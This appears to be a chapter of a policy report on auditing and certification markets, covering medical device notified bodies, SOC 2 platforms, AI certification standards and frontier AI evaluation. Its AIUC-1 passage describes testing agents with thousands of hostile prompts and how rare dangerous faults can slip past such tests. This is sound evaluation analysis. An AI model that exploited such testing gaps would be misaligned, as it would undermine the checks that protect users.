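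An auditor in Gujarat needed only about a day per visit, but evaluators of frontier AI need longer to learn how a developer's systems work and to arrange secure access to them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields should last more than one year, so that auditors don't have to keep starting again. Longer assignments would give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly, but the developer still could not dismiss a strict evaluator.

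Raji and colleagues also consider independent selection and payment important for useful AI audits. A government could change both fairly quickly by choosing auditors by lot and collecting the fees itself. It would take longer to build a regulator like Gujarat's, which already had legal limits to enforce and the power to cut off a factory's electricity before the reform.

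## Medical device certifiers in the European Union

Unlike Gujarat's pollution board, which took the choice of auditor away from factories, the European Union lets manufacturers of medical devices choose their certifier but tries to control which certifiers they can choose from. Except for low-risk products such as most bandages and wheelchairs, a device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that the manufacturer pays. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts this with the United States, where a government agency decides whether a company may sell a device.

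After two scandals, the EU made every notified body qualify again under stricter rules. Too few did so in time, so the EU had to postpone its deadlines. The EU AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some AI systems, and it has already faced similar delays.

### Who checks the certifiers

Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which checks whether testers and certifiers are competent. EU law forbids it from making a profit, selling the services it checks or competing with other states' accreditation bodies. A certifier normally has to apply in its own country, so it cannot pick a more lenient accreditor elsewhere.

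States can rely on accreditation when they designate notified bodies, but for medical devices a national authority makes its own assessment and then supervises the bodies it designates.

Manufacturers can hire any notified body in the Union that covers their kind of device, and the certificate is valid in every member state. A patient in Portugal may therefore depend on a certifier that Poland designated and supervises. The designating state gets the certifier's jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm from careless certification falls on other countries, so the state has less reason to be strict than the Union as a whole. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other states have joined the national authority in assessing organizations that apply to become notified bodies.

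### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to examine its product file and audit its quality system. The file named an approved medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the fraud from the inspectors. TÜV did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

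Suppose a factory uses a forbidden material on three days out of four and can hide it whenever it expects inspectors. They will find nothing in eight announced visits. If they arrive unannounced and test whatever is on the production line, they have a 75% chance of finding the material in one visit and a 94% chance in two.

Many auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution they could easily have measured. TÜV's main problem was that it had little chance of detecting the manufacturer's fraud, however willing it was to report it. Being paid by its client may still have played a part, because a certifier that insisted on tests the law did not require would have been more expensive than its competitors.

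PIP went bankrupt, so women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud by looking at delivery notes and invoices. A court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013 and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS's *PIP case*. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of TÜV.

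The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from them.

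Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. In France, a Toulon court held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods* (2017) noted that national courts disagreed about what certifiers must do.

Under the Court of Justice's test, a certifier must investigate once it has evidence of a problem. This gives certifiers little reason to look harder for problems, because those that look less will find less evidence. Stricter liability would correct this, but it could also raise certifiers' insurance costs or drive them out of the market, because one faulty product may injure thousands of people.

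### The fictitious hip

In 2012, undercover reporters for the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested the certifiers with a fictitious hip implant. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 of the 78 notified bodies, in five countries, and asked for price quotes. The journalists concluded that some bodies cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients.

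*The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* cites the investigation to illustrate how a substandard product could get through the checks. The reporters did not choose the 14 bodies at random or submit a full application to each, so the test could not show how common leniency was.

If manufacturers can choose their certifier, even a few lenient certifiers can harm patients. Suppose one body in ten would approve a dangerous hip implant. A manufacturer that applies to one body at random has a 10% chance of approval, but one that applies to 14 has a 77% chance that at least one will approve it (1 − 0.9¹⁴). The certificate is valid throughout the Union, so refusals by the other bodies would not protect patients.

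The 2017 rules make such opinion shopping harder. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new body about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. A body must also tell the others when a manufacturer withdraws an application. These rules resemble those for ships that change classification society, but they apply only once a manufacturer has formally applied. Before then, it can still ask several bodies for quotations and choose the one that seems least demanding.

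### Every certifier had to re-apply

National authorities scrutinised notified bodies more closely after 2012, and the number certifying devices under the rules then in force fell from 75 to 58 over several years. In 2017 the EU replaced those rules with two regulations, one for medical devices and one for diagnostic tests. The regulations required more clinical evidence from manufacturers, more expertise from notified bodies, and unannounced audits at least once every five years. Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation.

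Applications to certify under the new device regulation opened in November 2017. BSI became the first body to qualify in January 2019, and only 11 had done so by February 2020, three months before the regulation was due to apply. The EU postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic. Until then, bodies could still issue certificates under the old rules, so manufacturers still had certifiers.

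The table uses figures from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Team-NB is an association of notified bodies, and the totals for applications and certificates cover only its members. By 2025, 41 of the 52 designated bodies were members.

| End of year | Bodies designated for devices | Applications received since the start | Certificates issued since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
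| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Most old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. By the end of 2022, Team-NB's members had received about 7,200 more applications than they had issued certificates. They issued about 1,550 certificates that year, and at that rate would have issued only 2,200 more by the deadline. The gap is a rough measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and manufacturers withdraw some applications, but the members were clearly not going to finish in time.

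In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 to get the extension. The EU also twice extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests.

Waiting times are still long. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 53 bodies designated under the two regulations in March 2026. Among those that had certified both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, 51% usually took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, 31% took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer.

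Manufacturers were also responsible for some of this delay. In an earlier round of the same research, manufacturers' work took 58% of the time and notified bodies' work took 42%, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. In March 2026, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for medical devices judged that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

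### What the higher bar achieved

The number of notified bodies is now close to the 58 that remained under the old rules, so the reform caused a temporary shortage more than a permanently smaller market. Much of the shortage arose because the EU required certifiers to qualify again just as manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. Each certificate also took more work than before. The EU could have reduced the overlap by setting manufacturers' deadlines only once enough certifiers had qualified.

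The work is also unevenly spread. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new regulations, six had issued between 300 and 1,000, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. The median member had issued 68. These figures imply that the eight largest members issued at least 70% of the 17,260 certificates and that the two largest issued more than a third. Both shares are rough because the survey's average does not match its total.

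The shortage delayed manufacturers and led them to drop products. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study that the consultancy EY did for the Commission, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe, but others were probably useful devices that sold too few units to justify the cost of a new certificate.

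It is harder to tell whether certifiers became more rigorous. The Austrian institute counted 989 refusals among 31,902 device applications, or about 3%. But the most common reasons were that the device fell outside the certifier's designation or that the application was incomplete. A strict certifier may also refuse few applications, because it can make manufacturers correct faults before issuing a certificate.

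The shortage did weaken the incentive to be lenient, because a certifier with a long waiting list can quickly replace a client it loses by being strict. Also, only about 9% of the manufacturers that Team-NB's members serve are large companies, so few sizable certifiers are likely to depend on one client. An auditor of frontier AI developers would be in a much weaker position, because it would have perhaps ten possible clients.

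This effect may already be fading. Team-NB's members cut their assessment staff by 8% in 2025, the first fall in employee numbers in over ten years, and cut their use of outside assessors by 21%. Growth in certificates has slowed, and the Austrian institute recorded only 30 cases in which a body gave insufficient resources as a reason for refusing an application. If certifiers run short of work, keeping each client will matter more to them, and they will have more reason to be lenient.

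### Faster certificates

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) limits how long notified bodies may take. They get 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, 120 days to audit the quality system and 20 days to issue the certificate, for a total of 170 days. The product check has a 90-day limit and runs alongside the audit. The limits apply from February 25, 2027, according to the consultancy QbD Group's summary, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*.

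These limits are less drastic than they look, because a certifier can pause the time limit up to four times during the audit while the manufacturer corrects faults or answers questions. If a certificate takes 16 months and the certifier's own work takes 42% of that, the certifier needs just under seven months, while the regulation allows five and a half. A certifier also cannot refuse a certificate solely because time has run out.

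Notified bodies must publish reports on their timelines and on how their final charges compare with their quotations. The reports will help manufacturers compare speed and cost, but will not help patients compare rigour. They will probably strengthen competition on speed, as happened when American laboratories gained the right to compete with UL.

The Commission proposed a larger reform on December 16, 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the reform's best-known parts as looser classification rules for some devices, special routes for breakthrough products, more predictable timelines and an end to fixed five-year recertification. Without fixed recertification, certifiers would rely more on continuing supervision than on a new review every five years. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that certifiers asked in August 2026 for access to Eudamed, the EU's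 device database, so that they could direct their checks at the riskiest products.

*Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of German TÜV certifiers, warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members earn money from audits, so they have an interest in keeping them. But the association has a strong case here, because PIP's fraud went undetected through years of announced visits.

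The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on December 3, 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The TÜV-Verband objected the same day to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the AI Act. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

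The AI Act requires outside certification for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk.

| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Medical software, or a safety component of a product such as a lift, if the product's own law requires an outside assessment | The notified body that certifies the product |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer if it has fully applied recognised standards, otherwise a notified body |
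| Most other high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness | The developer |

General-purpose models have separate duties and do not need a notified body.

For products, the Act favours established certifiers. A body that certifies medical devices can check the AI requirements in the same procedure, once its national authority has confirmed that it has the necessary expertise. A specialist in testing AI cannot certify compliance with the AI requirements separately. It would have to work for an existing notified body or qualify to certify whole devices, including their electrical safety and clinical evidence.

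Specialist certifiers can enter the market more easily through biometric systems, but perhaps only for a while. Developers of these systems need a notified body until recognised standards exist. After that, a developer that follows the standards can assess its own system, and a certifier that has invested in biometric testing may lose much of its market.

Member states have been slow to set up the system. They had to name the authorities responsible for the AI Act by August 2, 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. A state without such an authority cannot designate notified bodies. It is unclear how many have been designated under the Act so far, and a document on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, lists guidelines on designating them among planned guidance.

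The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. Rules for systems such as hiring software moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first rules would have applied.

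The extra time may be only just enough. The first notified body under the 2017 device regulation qualified about 14 months after applications opened. An AI certifier that applied in December 2026 and waited as long would qualify in February 2028, six months before the rules for products apply. Its clients would have less than half the time that most device certifiers need to certify a new product.

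Delay can also reduce supply. A certifier that hired AI specialists for the original dates must pay them for another year with less work to do, while one that waited has saved money. If certifiers expect another postponement, they will put off hiring again, and the resulting shortage could become the reason for postponing.

Medical certifiers have shown interest in assessing AI, and the TÜV companies have invested in AI testing through their joint laboratory. In 2025, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were behind in appointing the authorities that would have to approve certifiers for this work. If the device reform exempts medical products from much of the AI Act, these certifiers will have less reason to build AI expertise, and the Act will lose some of its most experienced potential testers.

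## Security reports and management-system certificates for software companies

No law requires most software companies to hire a security auditor, but their customers often insist on it. A hospital that plans to store patient data with a software company may ask for a SOC 2 report before it signs the contract. Accounting firms, many of them small, sign these reports, while software platforms find many of the clients and gather the evidence. Software companies can now also buy certificates for AI, sometimes from the same auditors.

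### What a SOC 2 report covers

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, created System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. Before that, audit firms often checked data systems under SAS 70, an older standard not meant for the purpose, and their clients wrongly advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". Many companies now make the same mistake by calling themselves "SOC 2 certified". A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls over its customers' data are well designed and work. A control is a routine safeguard, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave.

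In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that a licensed accountant must sign a SOC 2 report and that the report offers the same level of assurance as a financial audit. But a report can cover any combination of five subjects (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so a report on security alone is no evidence that the company handles personal data properly.

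Reports also differ in depth. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. CBIZ's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* found that the share of SOC 2 reports with more than 150 security controls rose from 16% in 2023 to about 23% a year later. Companies normally share their reports only with customers and others who know the system, so outsiders cannot easily compare them.

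### From readiness tool to signed report

Suppose a start-up with 30 employees wants to sell scheduling software to a hospital. It subscribes to a compliance platform, which connects to the start-up's cloud servers, code and staff laptops and collects records of who has access to what. The platform lists missing controls and supplies template policies. Sacra's *Vanta at $220M/year* reports that Vanta, a leading platform, has prices starting at $10,000 to $15,000 for one standard and gets a client to SOC 2 in about 60 days.

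The start-up then needs an auditor, because a platform that is not an accounting firm cannot sign the report. The start-up can find an auditor itself or use one the platform recommends. The auditor logs in to the platform, examines the evidence and tests a sample of the controls. For example, the auditor might pick ten people who left during the year and check when the start-up closed their accounts. The auditor then signs the report, and the start-up sends it to the hospital.

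Automatic collection has advantages over the dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets that clients used to send, but it can also lead many auditors to miss the same problem. AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* repeats a December 2022 warning that auditors may rely on these tools without testing whether the tools work and their data are complete. If a platform's list omits certain laptops, every auditor who trusts that list will miss them.

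### Who owns the customer

There are dozens of platforms and many more audit firms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, one of the platforms. The largest platforms are much bigger than a typical small auditor. Vanta reports more than 16,000 customers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue, or about $19,000 per customer. *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that investors have valued the company at $4.15 billion.

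Counting only the firms that sign reports can therefore understate concentration. If the 261 audit firms had equal shares, their HHI would be 38. But if four platforms with equal shares supplied all these firms' clients, the HHI for platforms would be 2,500, well above the American threshold for high concentration. The real shares are unknown, and some audit firms also have a strong position. A-LIGN, which works with Vanta, has more than 4,000 clients.

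Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes how platforms dominate online searches for SOC 2 services and send clients to networks of often small accounting firms. Some platforms advertise reports within weeks or even hours. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA group on SOC 2, says mid-sized audit firms face "intense fee pressures". Linton and other critics compete with the cheap firms, but the platforms' own advertising supports the critics' account of how the market works. The platforms reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

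Dependence on a platform weakens DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients can risk being strict with any one of them. Suppose an audit firm has 200 clients that each pay $8,000, and one platform referred 150 of them. The firm would lose only 0.5% of its revenue if one client left over a critical report. But if the platform stopped working with the firm because its audits were slow or strict, the firm could lose up to $1.2 million, or 75% of its revenue.

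Contracts can increase the platform's power. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that may threaten an auditor's independence:

- The platform sells the audit as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- It imposes a fixed deadline, whatever problems the auditor finds.
- It may sit in on discussions between the auditor and the client.
- The auditor has to pay the platform for access to the evidence.
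- Neither side may disparage the other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a fault in the platform.

The AICPA's ethics code requires an auditor to refuse an engagement if it cannot reduce such threats to an acceptable level. The code binds accountants but not software companies, so an auditor that refuses may lose the work to a less careful one.

A platform also has a reputation to protect, because it could lose thousands of subscriptions if buyers start to reject its clients' reports. DeAngelo's argument may therefore apply better to a large platform than to the small firms that sign the reports. But the platform risks this loss only if buyers read the reports closely enough to recognise bad ones. A buyer that merely needs a document for its files gives neither the platform nor the auditor much reason to be strict.

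### Evidence on quality

Accounting firms review each other's SOC 2 work, as they reviewed each other's audits of listed companies before 2002. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signs 20 reports a month could sign 360 before that review.

Reviewers have also had trouble recognising mass-produced reports, because a copied report may look sound on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance suggesting that, when the warning signs are strong, reviewers compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards.

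The AICPA has not said how many firms fail this comparison. Pawlicki says most firms do the work properly, but also describes allegations that some accountants have signed reports without doing any work. Accountants enrolled in peer review should expect criticism for this, and those who are not enrolled or have no licence are breaking state law.

The most prominent allegations concern Delve, a compliance platform that two former MIT students founded in 2023. On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks (*Delve*, 2026). *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that DeepDelver is a former client. *The Delve Scandal* (Sherry) reports that the accusations drew on hundreds of allegedly leaked SOC 2 reports with the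 same wording.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports. It attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and says the pre-written board minutes were templates for clients to change. On April 3 the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign". By then, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

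Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because two companies with the same control can reasonably describe it the same way. Identical test results at companies with different systems would be harder to explain. But even by Delve's own account, the platform supplied the policy templates, collected the evidence and provided a draft report before the auditor tested the controls. The client's protection therefore depended heavily on an auditor that the platform may have recommended.

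Wispr Flow, a Delve client, began an internal audit after the allegations and found gaps "between policy and implementation". The gaps may have appeared after its last report, so the auditor did not necessarily miss them. Wispr Flow hired Drata, a rival platform, and another client, 11x, said it would also change provider. Delve offered clients free repeat audits and security tests.

A breach at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to more than 100 AI models, drew further attention to Delve. LiteLLM had advertised a SOC 2 report and a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management. On March 24, attackers published two versions of its software that could steal passwords and other credentials. Both versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification.

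The attackers got in through a compromised security scanner made by another company. LiteLLM said the damage was worse because it had stored release credentials permanently and had not locked the scanner to a specific version. A thorough auditor might have questioned both practices if they were within the scope of the audit. But attackers also breach carefully audited companies, and one case cannot show whether SOC 2 reduces breaches. Showing that would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without SOC 2 reports.

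LiteLLM's response is better evidence that compliance platforms, rather than auditors, have the main relationship with the customer. It announced it would seek new certification with Vanta, one such platform, while it was still looking for an auditor.

### Certificates for AI management and AI agents

The main AI standards differ in what the assessor examines.

| Standard | What the assessor examines | Who does the work | What a pass leaves open |
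|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's policies, responsibilities and risk procedures for AI | Certification bodies such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and Schellman | Whether a particular model behaves safely |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and consistency of bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Accreditation bodies | Whether those bodies could test a model |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's code, settings, logs and responses to hostile prompts | Auditors approved for AIUC-1 | How the agent behaves outside the tests or after a change |

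It is unclear how many companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. AI CERTs, which sells professional AI credentials, names Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the holders. Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year when the first of its known cybersecurity incidents occurred in January 2026. The certificate covers procedures rather than individual tests, so the incident does not prove the certifier was careless.

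ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's Mark Thirwell argued that it was needed to avoid "a ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers", according to Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard*. BSI sells certification and would gain if the standard kept out weaker competitors. But many British firms that offer AI assurance also develop AI, so concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable.

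Clients can resist intrusive checks even when the certifier is accredited. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that the American accreditation process for ISO/IEC 42001 at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, said few would ever want to.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance, launched it. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says an agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it can pass. Certificate holders include the software companies UiPath and Fieldguide, but it is hard to work out the total number from individual announcements.

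A test with thousands of prompts can miss a rare fault. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 requests, and the test prompts are no more likely than ordinary ones to trigger it. A test with 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of missing the fault (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). At 100,000 requests a day, the agent would do something dangerous about ten times a day. Well-designed hostile prompts should be more likely to trigger a fault, but only if it is of a kind the testers thought of.

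Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data an AIUC-1 audit covered. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's several roles create conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

Audit tools could also cause auditors to miss faults when they certify AI systems. Fieldguide makes a platform with AI agents for auditors. The agents hold an AIUC-1 certificate, and the platform supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies' agents (Fieldguide, 2026). If the tests that Fieldguide's agents passed did not cover a type of fault, auditors who use the platform could miss the same fault in their clients' agents.

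### Schellman's case for accredited assessors

Desai argues that the White House accord needs minimum qualifications for assessors. Assessors should disclose commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and, where appropriate, be accredited. They must also be free to report a serious fault when the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope of the work.

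Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, was the first certification body that the American accreditation board approved for ISO/IEC 42001 and the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. It would therefore start with an advantage if such approvals became compulsory. Desai acknowledges that assurance professionals are not automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai wants both kinds of expertise, at a cost smaller developers can afford.

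Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC as progress. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests suit changing systems better than an annual certificate, but a company could still replace the model behind its agent the day after a test and run the new one untested for three months.

The history of SOC 2 only partly supports Desai's case. SOC 2 auditors already need a licence and must follow an ethics code, yet their professional body now has to teach reviewers how to spot copied work. Qualifications can exclude unskilled people, but they do little to protect an auditor whose income depends on a platform that promises fast, favourable reports.

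## What market structure is likely for AI assurance

The older testing markets range from company auditing, where four firms do nearly all the largest audits, to SOC 2 reporting, where hundreds of small firms compete.

| Market | Suppliers | Who pays | Who oversees the testers | What drove concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and inspection | Thousands, but four have about 32% of outsourced work | Usually the manufacturer | Accreditation bodies, and regulators such as OSHA | Costly laboratories, site approvals, clients that sell in many countries |
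| Ship classification | More than 60, but four class about 64% of deadweight | Shipyard, then owner | Flag states, the EU, port inspectors | Insurers' preference for IACS members, the cost of maintaining technical rules |
| Company audit | Four firms audit about 90% of large American listed companies | The company | The PCAOB in the United States | Mergers to serve multinational clients, then Andersen's collapse |
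| Credit ratings | Three main agencies | Mostly borrowers | Financial regulators | Reputation with investors, rules that refer to ratings |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | 34 firms in 2011 | The factory, or a central pool in the experiment | The state pollution board | Little concentration, partly because each team could audit only 15 plants a year |
| Medical devices | 52 notified bodies, a few of which issue most certificates | The manufacturer | National authorities, with experts from other states | Stricter qualification rules, scarce assessors |
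| SOC 2 reports | At least 261 audit firms | The software company | The AICPA and state licensing boards | Platforms that find clients and collect evidence |

Some of these markets are much more concentrated than others, partly because their clients differ in size. A multinational wants an auditor with a global network, while a start-up may only need a licensed firm's signature. Costly official approval also keeps small firms out. Client payment cannot explain the difference, because the tested party normally pays in all these markets.

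Frontier AI testing has fewer clients than any of these markets. An evaluator that loses OpenAI as a client has perhaps five other developers to turn to, while a pollution auditor in Gujarat that lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others.

### What pushes AI testing towards fewer firms

Frontier testing has high fixed costs because an evaluator needs computing power, secure premises and people to defend its systems before it can test anything. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both attacks near misses and increased its spending on security. If such costs came to $6 million a year, an evaluator would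 have to recover $1 million from each client if it had six clients, or $3 million from each if it had two.

More thorough audits will cost more. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, needs more confidential information and relies less on the developer's own statements. The top two are not yet feasible. An auditor who only checks whether a retailer follows its own AI policy needs little equipment.

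Experts may be harder to get than computers. METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on METR's growth, and linked it to fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so steeply. Large firms can spend more on hiring, but few of their staff know how to test a frontier model. Anthropic also says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, so an evaluator cannot match the shares a developer offers, which are among the most valuable things its employees receive.

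Developers' reluctance to give outsiders access favours evaluators that already have it. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Each additional evaluator could leak secrets, so a developer has reason to keep using one it has already vetted, and may more readily trust one that a rival has vetted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

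But developers do not seem to want a single evaluator. In September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, though *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that it named no partner and set no terms of access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls them good choices but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise of employee-like access. Several narrow engagements can support more suppliers than one very deep engagement, which might support only one or two.

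Brand will probably matter most in the market for ordinary business certificates. A hospital's purchasing department has heard of BSI or Deloitte but is unlikely to know which specialist does the best tests. Readers of frontier evaluations include researchers and officials who can judge some of the work themselves, so a small evaluator can earn a strong reputation among them.

Accreditation would add another fixed cost. In a survey cited by the UK government, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A year's wait would inconvenience a large certification company, but it could use up most of a 15-person evaluator's savings.

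The effect of liability insurance is harder to predict. An evaluator that misses a dangerous fault could face claims far beyond its assets, and a small one may not find an insurer willing to cover that risk. But a large firm has much more to lose in court, so it might stay out of the market or insist on a contract that limits its liability. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. This would help small evaluators more, because they are less able to absorb a claim.

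### Two markets

Ordinary business uses of AI and frontier models need different kinds of assurance, and the market for each will probably develop differently.

Assurance for ordinary uses of AI, such as a bank's chatbot or a retailer's sales forecasts, has many clients, and much of the work follows published standards. This market resembles SOC 2 reporting and the TIC industry, and it already has many suppliers. The UK government expects the British AI assurance market to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would be about 30% a year, compared with 4% to 5% for testing and inspection worldwide. Even at half that rate, new firms will be able to find clients without taking them from established ones.

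The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, divides suppliers' services into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting. Many suppliers offer more than one of these, so some may audit their own advice.

Recent acquisitions suggest that software companies will concentrate this market faster than auditors will. *Dynatrace Purchases Arize for $915M* (Mergers & Acquisitions, 2026) reports that Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, bought Arize, which makes AI evaluation tools. *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026) describes a smaller deal for software that automates compliance with the EU AI Act. Security vendors have also bought AI specialists throughout 2026 (Palmer, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, 2026). These buyers are adding AI testing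 to platforms their customers already use. Hundreds of auditors might still sign certificates but rely on evidence from a few such platforms, as in SOC 2 reporting.

Frontier testing has few clients and few settled methods. The six companies that signed the White House accord may make up most of the American market. The nearest comparison is auditing the largest listed companies, but each Big Four firm has hundreds of such clients, and auditors have used much the same methods for decades.

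The largest recent deal in this market is between Anthropic and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work inside Anthropic that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That is at least $200 million a year from each, more than twice the annual funding of the UK AI Security Institute. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors seem to expect the work to be profitable.

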